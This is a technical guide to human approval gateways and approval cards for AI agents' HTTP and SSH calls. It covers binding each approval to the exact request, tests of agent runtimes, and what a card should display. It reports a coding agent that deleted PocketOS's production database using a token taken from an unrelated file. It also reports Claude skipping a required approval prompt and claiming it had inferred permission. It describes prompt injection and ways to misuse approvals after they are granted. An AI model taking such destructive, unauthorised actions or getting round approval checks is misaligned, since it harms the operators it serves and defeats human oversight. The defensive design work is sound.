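# Designing human approval cards for AI agents' HTTP and SSH requests

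## How an approval step works for an agent's HTTP and SSH calls

An approval card is the message a human reviewer reads before an AI agent may carry out one request. The agent writes the request, a program outside the agent holds it, and the reviewer approves or denies it. The requests covered here use HTTP, the protocol programs use to communicate with web services, or SSH, which is used to run commands on a remote computer.

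Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define an agent as a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software so that it can call and run external tools. Most useful tools need a credential, such as an API key, password or private key, to prove to a server whose authority a request carries. In *Claw Patrol*, the post releasing its own approval system, the software company Deno says it wanted agents to sort alerts, query logs and roll back bad releases. To do this, the agents needed access to many of the production systems an engineer has, including Amazon's cloud, GitHub, Slack and the company's databases, so a single tool call could delete the users table.

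A privileged call is an HTTP request or SSH command that uses a credential that can be used to change or expose something important. Reading a customer table with a production password is a privileged call even though it changes nothing, but fetching a public web page is not.

In *Security Firewall for Agents*, Deno's chief executive, Ryan Dahl (2026), recommends narrower credentials. These help, but permissions are hard to maintain across many services, and access to one system may open a route into another. Relying on the agent to refuse destructive requests is not enough either. Dahl reports that Anthropic's Opus model repeatedly refused to delete the users table when told to, but Deno's agents also read support messages from outside the company. Someone could plant instructions in one of those messages (a prompt injection) and mislead the agent into treating a destructive step as the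 correct next one.

### What a request consists of

An HTTP request has a method, a host, a path, headers and usually a body. By convention, the GET method reads data, POST creates or sends it, PUT and PATCH change it, and DELETE removes it. The host names the server, and the path names something on that server, sometimes with extra parameters after a question mark. Headers are labelled lines of further information, one of which usually contains the credential. The body holds the content. In an example from human.tech's *API Reference*, an agent sends a POST to the host slack.com and the path `/api/chat.postMessage`, with a body that contains the channel, C123456, and the text to post there. Changing only the body could post a different message to a different channel.

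An SSH request has fewer parts than an HTTP request, and the command string carries nearly all the meaning. The client connects to a host as a named user and proves its right to that account with a private key or a password. The account limits what the command can do. `root` can do almost anything on the machine, while `deploy` may be able to restart only one service. The server also has a key, which the client uses to recognise the machine. The command itself is one string of text that the server hands to a shell. suiflex's *SafeHell*, the manual for an SSH approval tool, tells users to pass the command as a single quoted string so that its quoting and operators are preserved exactly. An HTTP method hints at whether a request reads or writes, but SSH has no equivalent, so a command that checks a service's status arrives in the same form as one that erases a disk.

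### One call from start to finish

Suppose an agent named prod-codex tries to delete the repository acme/checkout on GitHub. It writes an ordinary DELETE request but puts a placeholder such as `{{github_pat}}` where the access token belongs, because it has never had the token.

Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, the documentation of a product that swaps credentials in this way, explains why an agent should not hold the real credential. A prompt injection can make the agent send its keys to an attacker. Anything in the agent's environment can end up in the text the model processes, and from there in the model provider's logs. Keys also end up in shell history and error reports, and a stolen key works from anywhere until someone replaces it. A stolen placeholder is useless to an attacker, but the agent can still make a harmful request that goes out with the real credential, so the approval pause is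 also needed.

The request goes to the gateway, the program outside the agent that holds the credentials. Web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway needs a way to read it. Deno's *Security Model* describes a method in which the agent's machine is set up to accept certificates that the gateway issues, so the gateway can decrypt each request, inspect it, and encrypt it again for the real destination. In a simpler method, used by TAP, a gateway from the company human.tech, the agent addresses the request to TAP itself and states the credential's name, the target and the method in headers.

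Next the gateway parses the request and compares it with the operator's rules. It forwards some requests immediately and refuses others. According to Deno's *Rules*, if a rule requires approval, the gateway pauses the request before contacting the destination, and the reviewer receives a card. If the reviewer approves, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub. If the reviewer denies the request, nobody answers in time, or the agent's program disconnects while waiting, GitHub receives nothing. After a denial or timeout, the gateway itself returns an error to the agent. An approval is useful only if the gateway then sends the exact request shown on the card, a property called binding.

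Swapping in a token is the easy case. Dahl mentions cookies, database logins and Amazon's request-signing scheme, each of which needs its own handling. For SSH, Deno's gateway logs in with the real key and passes the authenticated session back, so the agent takes no part in authentication.

Gateways also differ in how they wait for approval. Deno's gateway holds the connection open, and the company suggests giving the reviewer 90 seconds and setting the agent's timeout to 240 seconds so that the agent doesn't time out first. TAP immediately returns a link and a transaction number, and the agent checks back until the request has been sent, been denied or expired, which happens after an hour by default. The choice matters for the card's design because 90 seconds is very little time for a reviewer who has to look something up.

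### Where the pause can sit

The simplest place for an approval step is inside the agent's own program. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a rule can allow a command, forbid it, or prompt the user first, depending on whether the command's argument list matches a pattern. A prompt there can draw on the whole conversation and the files the agent is working on. But it covers only the command the agent launches, and the launched program can then make network calls that the prompt didn't show.

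Dahl argues that a security plugin inside untrusted software inherits the problem it is meant to solve, since the safeguard then runs in the same place as the manipulated agent. Michael and Roesner found a case where an approval prompt did not appear. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking, and a tag on the call stated that it required no approval. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. An email draft is harmless, but the setting's name implies that Claude will ask first, and the only other options were to always allow the action or to block it.

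A network gateway receives all the traffic that the agent's machine sends through it, whichever tool sent it. How much the gateway can show a reviewer depends on how far it parses that traffic. NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026) describes a screen that shows the host, the port and the program trying to connect. With those details, a reviewer can judge whether the agent should connect to that server, but not what it intends to do there. A gateway that parses HTTP can also show the method, path and body. It doesn't have access to the conversation, so any reason on the card has to come from the agent and may be wrong.

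The agent writes every field of the request, so it can put anything in them. It can't reach the credential, the rules or the decision if the separation holds. Deno says its own separation is stronger when the gateway runs on a different machine from the agent. In that setup, the agent can have full administrator rights on its own host and still not get the stored credentials. When both run on one machine, only the operating system's user accounts keep them apart, and an agent that can become administrator without a password defeats the separation. Traffic that bypasses the gateway goes out without the gateway's credentials. The gateway itself now needs protection because it holds the production credentials.

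A separate device, such as the reviewer's phone or a hardware security key, can supplement a gateway but cannot replace it, because the phone displays only what the gateway sends. It helps most when the agent runs on the reviewer's own computer, since the agent cannot control the separate device's screen or button. human.tech's *Policies & Approval* offers messages in the chat app Telegram and, for chosen credentials, a passkey step with a face scan, a fingerprint or a hardware key. A passkey gives good evidence of who approved a request, but no evidence that they understood it. TAP's default channel uses no second device. The agent relays the approval link to the user in the conversation, so the reviewer reads the agent's account of the request before opening the page with the details. A builder who keeps that channel has to make sure the page is clear without the agent's account.

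### Three working systems

Claw Patrol, Deno's open-source gateway, handles HTTP and the protocols used by the database systems Postgres and ClickHouse and by Kubernetes, which manages server clusters. Deno called it alpha software at launch, and Deno's *clawpatrol* (2026) lists version 0.5.8, still below 1.0, on 19 July. Its SSH support seems to be changing. Deno's undated rules guide describes SSH sessions as opaque streams that rules cannot gate, but the July release includes a component for SSH rules.

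Reviewers approve or deny Claw Patrol requests on a web dashboard or in Slack, a workplace chat service. The Slack message links to the dashboard by default and includes approve and deny buttons only if the operator turns them on. According to Deno's *Config Reference*, the operator can also write the message, with slots for details such as the method, the path and single fields of the body, or have an AI model add a summary. Two companies using the same gateway can therefore show their reviewers very different cards. An operator can also have an AI model check the request against a written policy before a person reviews it. Deno does this with customer-support replies, where a model checks the draft's tone and formatting and then a person approves or edits it. A request that matches no rule goes through without a card.

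TAP (Tool Authorization Protocol) covers HTTP calls. According to human.tech's *TAP*, it is available as a hosted service or as source code that operators can run themselves. Its Telegram approval message shows the agent's name, the credential's name, the method, the target URL, a preview of the body, and buttons to approve or deny. The preview may leave out the part of the body that matters. This is still the fuller of the two HTTP cards, chiefly because it names the credential, and a request that is harmless with a test account's key can do serious damage with the production key. human.tech's *How It Works* calls approvers "semi-trusted", meaning that they may read the details of a request but not the credential's secret value. If an operator chooses TAP's gated mode and sets no policy for a credential, reads pass automatically and everything else waits for approval.

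SafeHell does the same job for SSH alone, on the user's own computer. It is at version 0.3.0, and its developer, suiflex, advises users to review its security model and limitations before using it on production systems. A separate terminal window shows the project, the endpoint, the command and a reason. The command runs only after the reviewer types `y`, unless the project has listed it for automatic approval, and stored passwords stay encrypted until then. On the first connection to an unknown server, the window also shows the fingerprint of the server's key and asks whether to trust it. For file transfers, the window shows the remote command that will perform the transfer. This is useful because the reviewer sees what will run instead of a label such as "download file". The reason comes with the request (suiflex's example is "check deployment") and doesn't have to match the command. SafeHell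 is also less isolated from the agent than a gateway on another machine, and suiflex doesn't guarantee that another program running under the same user account can't bypass it.

Asking a person for approval is much more common in products than in research. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, three enforce their rules by asking the user as each decision comes up. Of the five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex did so at least some of the time. In the fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the remote browser. These prompts are part of the agents' own products, so they are evidence that many people already answer such questions, but very little evidence of how many companies run a gateway. Michael and Roesner also worry about approval fatigue, where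 frequent prompts wear people down until they grant too much.

Deno's *The security firewall for agents*, the home page for Claw Patrol, shows a sample approval in a Slack channel. The card reads "prod-codex wants to DELETE /repos/acme/checkout", and after 14 seconds a colleague approves it with the remark "that's fine". The card gives the agent, method and path, but not the host, the credential or any sign of whether the repository is in use. This is an advertisement, and a real card may well include more. If checkout runs the live shop, a colleague who knows that would deny the request, but anyone else would have to guess or look elsewhere. A card works if it gives reviewers enough information to recognize a request they should deny, without looking anything up.

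## Tying the approval to the exact request that runs

Even a clear card is little help if a different request can run under its approval. Suppose acme has two repositories, `checkout-v1`, which it has retired, and `checkout-v2`, which runs the live shop. The agent prod-codex asks to delete `checkout-v1`, and a colleague who knows both repositories rightly approves. If the gateway records only that prod-codex may delete a repository, the agent can change the path to `checkout-v2` and delete the live shop's repository under the same approval.

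Even without an attacker, the request that runs can differ from the one the reviewer read. A language model writes each request afresh, so an agent that retries after a pause may produce something slightly different. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) says an approval protects something only if a compromised agent can't produce it and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. Keeping the gateway out of the agent's reach addresses the first condition, and binding the approval to the exact request addresses the second.

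### Signed documents and bank payments

In the late 1990s, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, who were working on legally binding digital signatures for European projects, called this principle "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the phrase is strictly false, because a signature covers the bits of a document and the signer sees only one possible representation of them. Similarly, the reviewer of an approval card reads the gateway's rendering of a request, not the bytes that reach GitHub. The gateway therefore has to produce both from one stored record, or they can differ.

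EU payment law has a version of this rule for bank customers, called "dynamic linking" (Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389). The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. A thief who gets the code for a €20 payment to a bakery therefore can't use it to send €2,000 to someone else. The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering.

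An HTTP request may have dozens of fields that matter, compared with two main ones in a payment, so the rule has to be adapted for agents. Its treatment of batches is a poor model because the code has to be specific only to the total and the payees, not to the amount each payee receives. A batch of deletions has no total, so an approval for a batch of agent calls has to cover each call in full.

### The procedure

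The steps below largely follow ASU (Agent Step-Up), a gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built as a reference design.

1. Parse the call. The gateway turns the request into a record with named fields, such as method, host and path, and refuses anything it can't parse. ASU has a fixed list of arguments for each tool and denies a call that contains an unknown one.
2. Put the record in canonical form, meaning a single fixed spelling for the same content. JSON, the text format most web services use for structured data, allows fields in any order, optional spaces, and either 4.50 or 4.5 for the same number. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, give rules that sort the fields by name, remove the spaces and fix the format of numbers.
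3. Compute the digest with SHA-256, a standard function that turns text of any length into 256 bits. Nobody has published a practical way to find two records with the same result.
4. Render the card from the stored record. The agent's explanation stays outside the record and can't alter any field in it.
5. Record the decision against the digest, with the reviewer's identity, an expiry time and a nonce (a random value that belongs to this one approval). UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, has pseudocode for such a record with an expiry of 15 minutes. A gateway that sends the request as soon as the reviewer approves needs only a few seconds.
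6. Mark the approval as used before sending anything. This has to be one indivisible operation, so that two simultaneous attempts can't both find the approval unused. If the gateway crashes between marking and sending, the agent has to ask again, which is better than paying an invoice twice.
7. Send the stored record. If the agent has submitted the request a second time, compare the digests and refuse if they differ. ASU returns an error in that case and runs nothing.

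A gateway that already holds the request doesn't need a second copy from the agent, and the safest design never accepts one. The digest is still useful because it ties the reviewer's decision to a specific record and reveals any later change to that record.

The check in the last step belongs in the code that sends the request. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a design record from a web publishing system, describes a case where the digest check was instead in the handler for one approval screen. A second screen that could also approve calls had no digest. On the same code path, a destructive call could run even if the program had failed to save who approved it. A gateway that takes decisions from both a dashboard and Slack could easily have the same flaws. It should save the decision before sending the request, and stop if the save fails.

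Converting requests to canonical form can erase differences between them. Under RFC 8785, a number must fit the 64-bit floating-point format that JavaScript uses, which can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. A parser that uses this format reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. If those are account identifiers, two requests about different accounts get the same canonical text and digest. RFC 8785 recommends writing such numbers as strings, but a gateway can't control how an agent or a web service writes them. It can store the body's exact bytes, put their digest in the record, and send the same bytes. RFC 8785 also forbids two fields with the same name in one object. A gateway should refuse such a body, since the card could show one value while the destination acts on the other.

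There is an argument for tying the approval to what a request means instead of its exact text. *CAVA* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' actions while they run, points out that a decision tied to one text does not cover another text with the same effect. This is a serious weakness in a rule that forbids something, because an agent can get past the rule by rewording the command. An approval tied to exact text fails more safely, because a reworded command needs a new card. The more a gateway interprets a request before computing the digest, the more chances it has to ignore a difference that matters, which is the dangerous mistake for an approval.

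A digest of the request also doesn't prove what the card displayed. When operators write the message, as in Deno's gateway, a detailed card and a nearly empty one could have the same request digest. Bernstein's *Approval cards*, the documentation of an open-source project, describes a program that computes a SHA-256 digest over all the card's fields. The program refuses a decision that doesn't repeat that digest or that arrives after the card has expired. This ties the decision to the card's contents, but the gateway still has to run the request described on the card. If the card's fields include the request digest, the card's digest covers both the card and the request.

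### One changed character

For the deletion of `checkout-v1`, a simplified record in canonical form is a single line:

```
{"agent":"prod-codex","body":"","credential":"github_pat","host":"api.github.com","method":"DELETE","path":"/repos/acme/checkout-v1","port":443,"query":"","scheme":"https"}
```

The gateway computes this line's digest, A, which is usually written as 64 letters and digits. When the reviewer approves at 14:02, the gateway stores the decision with digest A, the reviewer's name and an expiry of 14:17.

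At 14:03 the agent submits the request with `/repos/acme/checkout-v2` as the path. The record differs by only one character, but SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that about half of the new digest's 256 bits differ from A's. The gateway only checks whether the digests match. They don't, so it refuses the request and sends nothing to GitHub.

If the agent then submits the original request with its fields in another order, canonical form restores the order, the digest is A again, and the deletion runs. If the agent sends another copy a minute later, the digest is still A, but the gateway refuses the request because it has marked the approval as used. If the agent had waited until 14:18, the approval would have expired and the reviewer would have seen a new card.

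### What the digest has to cover

The gateway can't detect changes made after approval to anything outside the digest. The record therefore needs to contain every material field, including those the card shortens.

| | HTTP | SSH |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Scheme, host and port | Host, port and the fingerprint of the server's key |
| Authority | Credential identity | Credential identity and the login name |
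| Action | Method, full path and query | Exact command string |
| Content | Exact bytes of the body, and every header the agent sets | Anything the command will read from its input, environment variables the client sends, and the contents and destination of any file it transfers |
| Context | Agent, session and expiry time | Agent, session and expiry time |

The credential's identity is easy to leave out of the approval record because the agent sends only a placeholder. Without that identity, an approval for the test account would also match the same request made with the production key. The record doesn't include the secret value.

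Some headers can't be in the digest because they don't exist yet. For example, Amazon's request-signing scheme needs a signature and a timestamp that the gateway adds just before sending the request. The gateway needs a short, fixed list of headers it may add or replace, and it should send every other header exactly as recorded.

ASU's record doesn't quite fit HTTP or SSH. It keeps only the scheme, host, port and path of a URL, but on many services the query string determines how much a request deletes. It also stores a shell command as a list of separate arguments. That works for a program started on the local machine, but over SSH the remote shell splits the command itself, so the gateway has to tie the approval to the exact command string.

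An approval message that shows a tidied version of a command can hide what will actually run. OpenClaw, which lets an AI agent run commands on a real computer, had this security fault in versions up to 2026.3.8. Its approval message could show a harmless inner command while the computer ran a different program wrapped around it, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026), which rates the fault as high severity. OpenClaw's developers fixed it by binding approvals to the exact arguments that will run, and kept the inner command only as a secondary preview.

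### Tests of the reference design and of ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU against approvals that name only a run or a session. They scripted four ways to misuse an approval after a reviewer grants it: changing the arguments, replaying a used approval, extending a standing grant to a new recipient, and redirecting a file path through a changed link. All four worked every time against the run and session approvals and never against ASU. The reviewers were simulated, but this hardly matters because changing the arguments, replaying an approval and changing a link all happen after the review. Kodathala and colleagues call the result expected.

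They also modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. Tamarin proved that each approval allows at most one run, however many sessions there are. The proof that only the approved action runs depends on three assumptions: the reviewer decides from the trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation, only the owner can register the first approval device, and the page shows the card that belongs to the approval. ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval, excluding network delays and the reviewer's thinking time.

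The same authors then audited ten agent runtimes, the software libraries developers use to build and run agents. They ran test programs against nine of them, with a stand-in for the language model, and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. A mechanism failed if, after approval, someone could change what ran by using the ordinary means of resuming a run, or, in CrewAI's case, if later code in the same run could change it. A mechanism got a partial result if the change required write access to the stored session, and it passed if neither method worked.

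| Approval mechanism | Result | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It rejected a resumed run with different arguments |
| AutoGen's approval for running code | Pass | It ran exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The arguments stay on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | It resisted five mismatched confirmations, but someone who can write to the session store can swap the arguments |
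| LangGraph | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state on resuming |
| Agno | Fail | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state on resuming |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | It ran arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI's check before a tool call | Fail (low severity) | A later piece of code could change arguments that an earlier one had approved |

In five of the mechanisms, including OpenAI's, the testers could also run an approved call a second time by restoring an earlier saved state and resuming from it. The approval had no nonce or expiry of its own, so restoring the old state made it look unused.

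This kind of fault can also persist after it is first reported. Another researcher, Adithyan Arun Kumar, had described arguments changing after approval in Agno versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced the fault in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

These results are for default behaviour. A careful team could close several of the gaps, for example by adding a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume a run, and any of the libraries may change in its next release. A pass also doesn't mean that the reviewer saw the right thing. MCP's Python SDK passed on binding, but in a separate test two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, produced identical approval prompts. Still, with four failures out of eight, builders shouldn't assume that a library's pause feature includes binding. They can check by approving a request, changing one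 argument, resuming the run, and seeing what runs.

### Microsoft's and OpenClaw's designs

Microsoft's ADR 0030 is a design document for its Agent Governance Toolkit, accepted in June 2026. It specifies nearly the same procedure as ASU. A digest covers the whole action in RFC 8785 form, each approval works once, and the toolkit refuses the action if any check fails. ADR 0030 also doesn't allow a language model's output to replace a human decision. Kodathala and colleagues call it the strongest design they tested other than their own. When they changed a request after approval, the toolkit refused it because the digests didn't match.

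The toolkit departs from RFC 8785 by writing decimal numbers in Python's format. For three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another language would compute a different digest. This mismatch makes a valid approval fail but doesn't let a wrong request run. A larger gap for builders is that ADR 0030 leaves the card to the surrounding program, so a team could adopt it in full and still show its reviewers almost nothing.

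OpenClaw's developers had a different problem, because a command often runs a file that can change while the reviewer is reading. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval covers the working directory, the exact arguments, any environment settings in the request and, where it applies, the full path of the program. OpenClaw stores these details as a plan when it asks for approval, then runs the stored plan. If the caller has since changed the command, directory, agent or session, OpenClaw rejects the run.

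For a script, OpenClaw also tries to bind the file itself, and it denies the run if the file has changed since the approval. If it can't identify exactly one file to bind, it won't create an approval. The developers describe the file binding as best-effort, because a script can load other files that OpenClaw doesn't track. ADR 0030's record is more general, but for commands OpenClaw's binding covers more, because it extends to the code that the command starts.

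### What binding leaves open

A digest fixes the request, but the system at the other end can still change. If a colleague moves the live shop back to `checkout-v1` at 14:02, the approved deletion still matches its digest at 14:03. The UT Austin slides add preconditions to the record that the reviewer approves. In their example, an agent requests approval to publish a make-up quiz, and the record states that the quiz has no attempts and isn't public. The program rechecks both facts just before it acts. If either has changed, it stops and prepares a new request for approval.

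A short gap remains between that check and the action unless the server does the checking. Some web services support this through the `If-Match` header. The client uses it to send the version of the item it last saw, and the server refuses the change if the item has a newer version. SSH has no such header. The command can include its own test before the destructive part, but the reviewer then has a longer command to read.

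Scripts on a remote machine are harder to bind to an approval than the local scripts OpenClaw handles. For the SSH command `bash /opt/release.sh`, the digest covers the command but not the file's contents. OpenClaw can bind a script because it enforces the approval on the machine that has the file, whereas an SSH gateway usually runs on a different machine. The gateway could fetch the file's digest when it creates the card and again before it runs the command, but the file could still change between the second fetch and execution. Including the script's text in the request is safer because the digest then covers the text and the reviewer can read it.

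A web server can respond to a request with a redirect to another address, and many HTTP programs follow redirects automatically. This could send the approved body, or even the credential, to a host that the server chose and nobody reviewed. The gateway should instead return the redirect to the agent, which can make a new request to that address. The gateway then checks the new request against the rules and shows another approval card if they require one.

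### Whether a second device helps

ASU sends its card to the reviewer's phone, where a passkey signs a value that includes the digest. Kodathala and colleagues compared this with showing the same card on the agent's own machine, with no second device and no signature. The two versions gave equal results in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every test based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The other three comparisons differed because only the phone version offered standing grants. The researchers report that the second device added nothing measurable.

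However, none of their experiments compromised the machine's display, and they acknowledge that the two versions were therefore bound to perform alike. A separate device is meant for cases where the computer's screen can't be trusted. Malware on a home computer can alter both the payment a customer sees and the payment the computer sends, which is why banks often give customers a small device with its own screen. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue that the integrity of a general-purpose computer is so hard to assess that digital signing on one is untrustworthy in principle. The ASU experiments provide no evidence for or against that argument.

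A passkey on a phone only partly solves this problem. The passkey signs a value without displaying it, so the reviewer still has to trust the web page to show an accurate card. *OASNT* (2026), an individual's IETF draft that is not an adopted standard, proposes that a key in the device's secure hardware sign a digest of the action, a digest of the text as the user saw it, and the device's own assessment of whether its software is intact.

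A signature is also useful as evidence afterwards, because anyone with the reviewer's public key can check that the reviewer's device approved a particular digest, without trusting the gateway's log. According to the audit, none of the ten runtimes produces such a record. The IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another individual draft, sets out a format for receipts that people outside the operator's organisation could verify.

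Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worthwhile if the agent's machine may be compromised, or if someone will later have to prove the approval to a third party. That seems right, and a tool like SafeHell would benefit from one. If the gateway runs on a different machine from the agent and the reviewer uses a laptop that the agent can't reach, the card is already on a separate device, and a phone mainly adds the signature.

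## What to show for an HTTP request

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the request that did it. The agent sent one POST to `https://backboard.railway.app/graphql/v2`, an address that belongs to PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The body was a single line, in which Crane's version shortens the identifier:

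```
{"query":"mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}
```

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging (a copy of the system for testing), found that some credentials didn't match, and decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a disk that Railway provides. The volume held the production database. The agent took a Railway token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains.

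Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. Crane places the deletion on a Friday, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it the 24th. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date.

No gateway stood between the agent and Railway, so no reviewer saw an approval card. The case is still a good test of a card's design, because a request that only lists PocketOS's volumes would have the same method, host and path. The danger was entirely in the body and the credential.

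### The method

RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, sorts methods by two properties. A method is safe if the client doesn't ask to change anything on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe. A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times should have the same effect as sending it once. All the safe methods are idempotent, and so are PUT and DELETE. For example, deleting a repository twice should have the same effect as deleting it once.

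A request can be safe or idempotent in RFC 9110's sense and still do harm. For example, a GET that downloads the whole customer table counts as safe. Idempotence matters for the gateway mainly because of retries. If the connection drops before the server answers, the gateway cannot determine whether the request took effect, and RFC 9110 forbids a proxy to repeat a non-idempotent request automatically. When this happens to a POST, the gateway should report the outcome as unknown. If the agent asks again, the new card should mention that an identical request may already have gone through. Otherwise, the reviewer may approve a second payment thinking it is the first.

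The standard also recommends that software distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it presents actions to a user. A card can do this with a few words after the method, such as "DELETE (removes data)". Without information about the service, a gateway can accurately label POST only as "may change data".

PUT and DELETE need more explanation. PUT replaces everything at an address with the request's body, so a field that the body leaves out may disappear. The approver can't see this from the body alone, but the gateway can fetch the current version first and list what the request would remove. For DELETE, the HTTP standard lets the server decide whether to destroy the data or only detach it from its address. Whether anyone can undo a deletion therefore depends on the service, so the operator has to find this out and store it in the gateway.

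A safe method describes only what the client asks for, and a badly built server may do something else. RFC 9110 gives the example of an address like `page?do=delete` and requires the site's owner to disable that action when it is requested with a safe method. Responder, a web framework, carried out state-changing operations that arrived by GET until its developers fixed it. Such servers are a problem for gateways that let reads through, as TAP does in its gated mode. TAP's address rules also ignore the query string, so an operator who wanted a card for `page?do=delete` would have to require approval for every request to `page`.

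POST causes the opposite problem, because many services use it for reading. One of TAP's sample policies automatically approves a POST to `/conversations.list`, while a POST to `/chat.postMessage` needs a person's approval. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, point out that nobody can tell that a POST only performs a search without knowing the server. Their standard, published in June 2026, adds the QUERY method, which is safe and idempotent like GET but has a body like POST. Gateways should recognise it, though most long searches will probably still use POST for years.

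With GraphQL, the query language in the PocketOS request, the HTTP method is almost useless for telling reads from changes. A GraphQL service usually puts its whole API at one address, and a POST to that address can carry either a query, which reads data, or a mutation, which changes something. Under the draft specification from GraphQL (2022), servers must accept POST and must not require different addresses for queries and mutations. They must also refuse mutations sent by GET, so a GET to a compliant server only reads.

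Finally, some clients can send only GET and POST, so some servers let a header in a POST request replace the method. Express' *method-override* describes an add-on for a JavaScript framework that reads the replacement from the header `X-HTTP-Method-Override` by default. Ktor's *XHttpMethodOverride* describes the same feature in another framework, where a request with DELETE in that header runs the code for deletions. Microsoft's *X-HTTP-Method* specifies a data protocol in which a server without this feature must ignore the header and treat the request as an ordinary POST, which inserts a record. The same request can therefore delete a record on one server and add one on another. According to API Handyman's *API Design Tips And Tricks*, an API may also need to accept the replacement method as a query parameter, such as `_method`.

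The gateway can't determine from the request whether the server will honour a method override, so it should refuse requests that contain one unless the operator has recorded that the service needs them. For those services, when a POST is overridden to DELETE, the card should show "DELETE (sent as POST)" and the gateway should apply its rules for DELETE.

### The real destination

The scheme is either `https`, which encrypts the request, or `http`, which exposes the credential to anyone on the network path. The gateway should not add a production credential to an `http` request. The port matters when it isn't the usual 443, because another port on the same machine may reach a different program, such as an administration interface.

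The card should show the full host name on its own line. Whoever owns `example.net` controls every name that ends in `.example.net`, so cutting off the right end of a long name hides the part that identifies the owner. A name that doesn't fit should continue on the next line. A label such as "GitHub" can appear beside the host name if it comes from the operator's own list, but can't replace it.

Host names can also contain letters outside the English alphabet. The network uses an equivalent in plain letters, digits and hyphens that starts with `xn--`, so `münchen.example` is sent as `xn--mnchen-3ya.example`. Letters from different alphabets can look identical in the card's typeface, but the `xn--` form distinguishes them. The card should show both forms and note that the name contains non-English letters. Reviewers at a company that uses only plain names for its services can then easily spot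 an unusual one.

Sometimes the agent gives a numeric IP address instead of a name. The same address can be written in several ways, so the gateway should convert it to the standard form and add whether it is public or private and how the operator's inventory describes it, such as "10.0.4.17, private address, acme's billing server" or "public address, not in the inventory". A name found by looking up the address in public records is weaker evidence, because whoever runs the address can choose that name.

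Private addresses need particular care because the gateway may be able to reach machines that the agent can't. Programs on many cloud machines get their temporary credentials from one such address, 169.254.169.254. The gateway should refuse these requests by default instead of asking a reviewer to recognise the address. A host name can also resolve to a private address, so the gateway has to check the address it will actually connect to.

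The operator can settle much of this before any card appears by listing the hosts where each credential is valid. TAP enforces this list even when the operator has set it to approve everything automatically. The card should still show the host, because one credential may be valid for both the staging and the production server.

When an agent follows a redirect that the gateway returned to it, the card for the new request should show which server supplied the address and whether the method changed. RFC 9110 allows a client to change a POST to a GET after a 301 or 302 response, but requires it to keep the method after a 307. An approved POST could therefore become a GET or be sent in full to a second server, depending on the status code the first server returns.

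A redirected request may carry the credential with it. Kenichi Ishibashi (2023) announced in *Intent to Ship* that Chrome would drop the `Authorization` header, which usually holds the credential, when a redirect leads to a different site, as all the browser makers had agreed to do. But gateways use ordinary HTTP libraries, which vary in whether they drop the header. GitLab's *fetch*, a security advisory, reports that the `fetch` function in Deno, a JavaScript runtime, kept the header and so leaked the credential to the second domain. (Claw Patrol is a separate program, written in Go.) A builder should turn off automatic redirects in the gateway's HTTP library, then test it against a server that redirects to another host.

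### Path and query

The gateway should display the whole path, because the end usually determines what the request does. One of TAP's examples automatically approves requests to `/repos/*/*/git/refs` on GitHub, where an agent can create a branch, but requires a person to approve requests to `/repos/*/*/git/refs/heads`, where it can delete a branch or overwrite its history. A card that cut the path off after `refs` would make these requests look the same. Cutting the middle would hide the account and repository names.

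The card should also show the path as the server will interpret it. An address can contain codes that stand for characters, such as `%2F` for a slash, and `..`, which means "go up one level". The gateway should resolve these before it applies its rules, then show the resolved path on the card and send that same path to the server. If it can't be sure how the server will interpret a code, it is safer to refuse the request.

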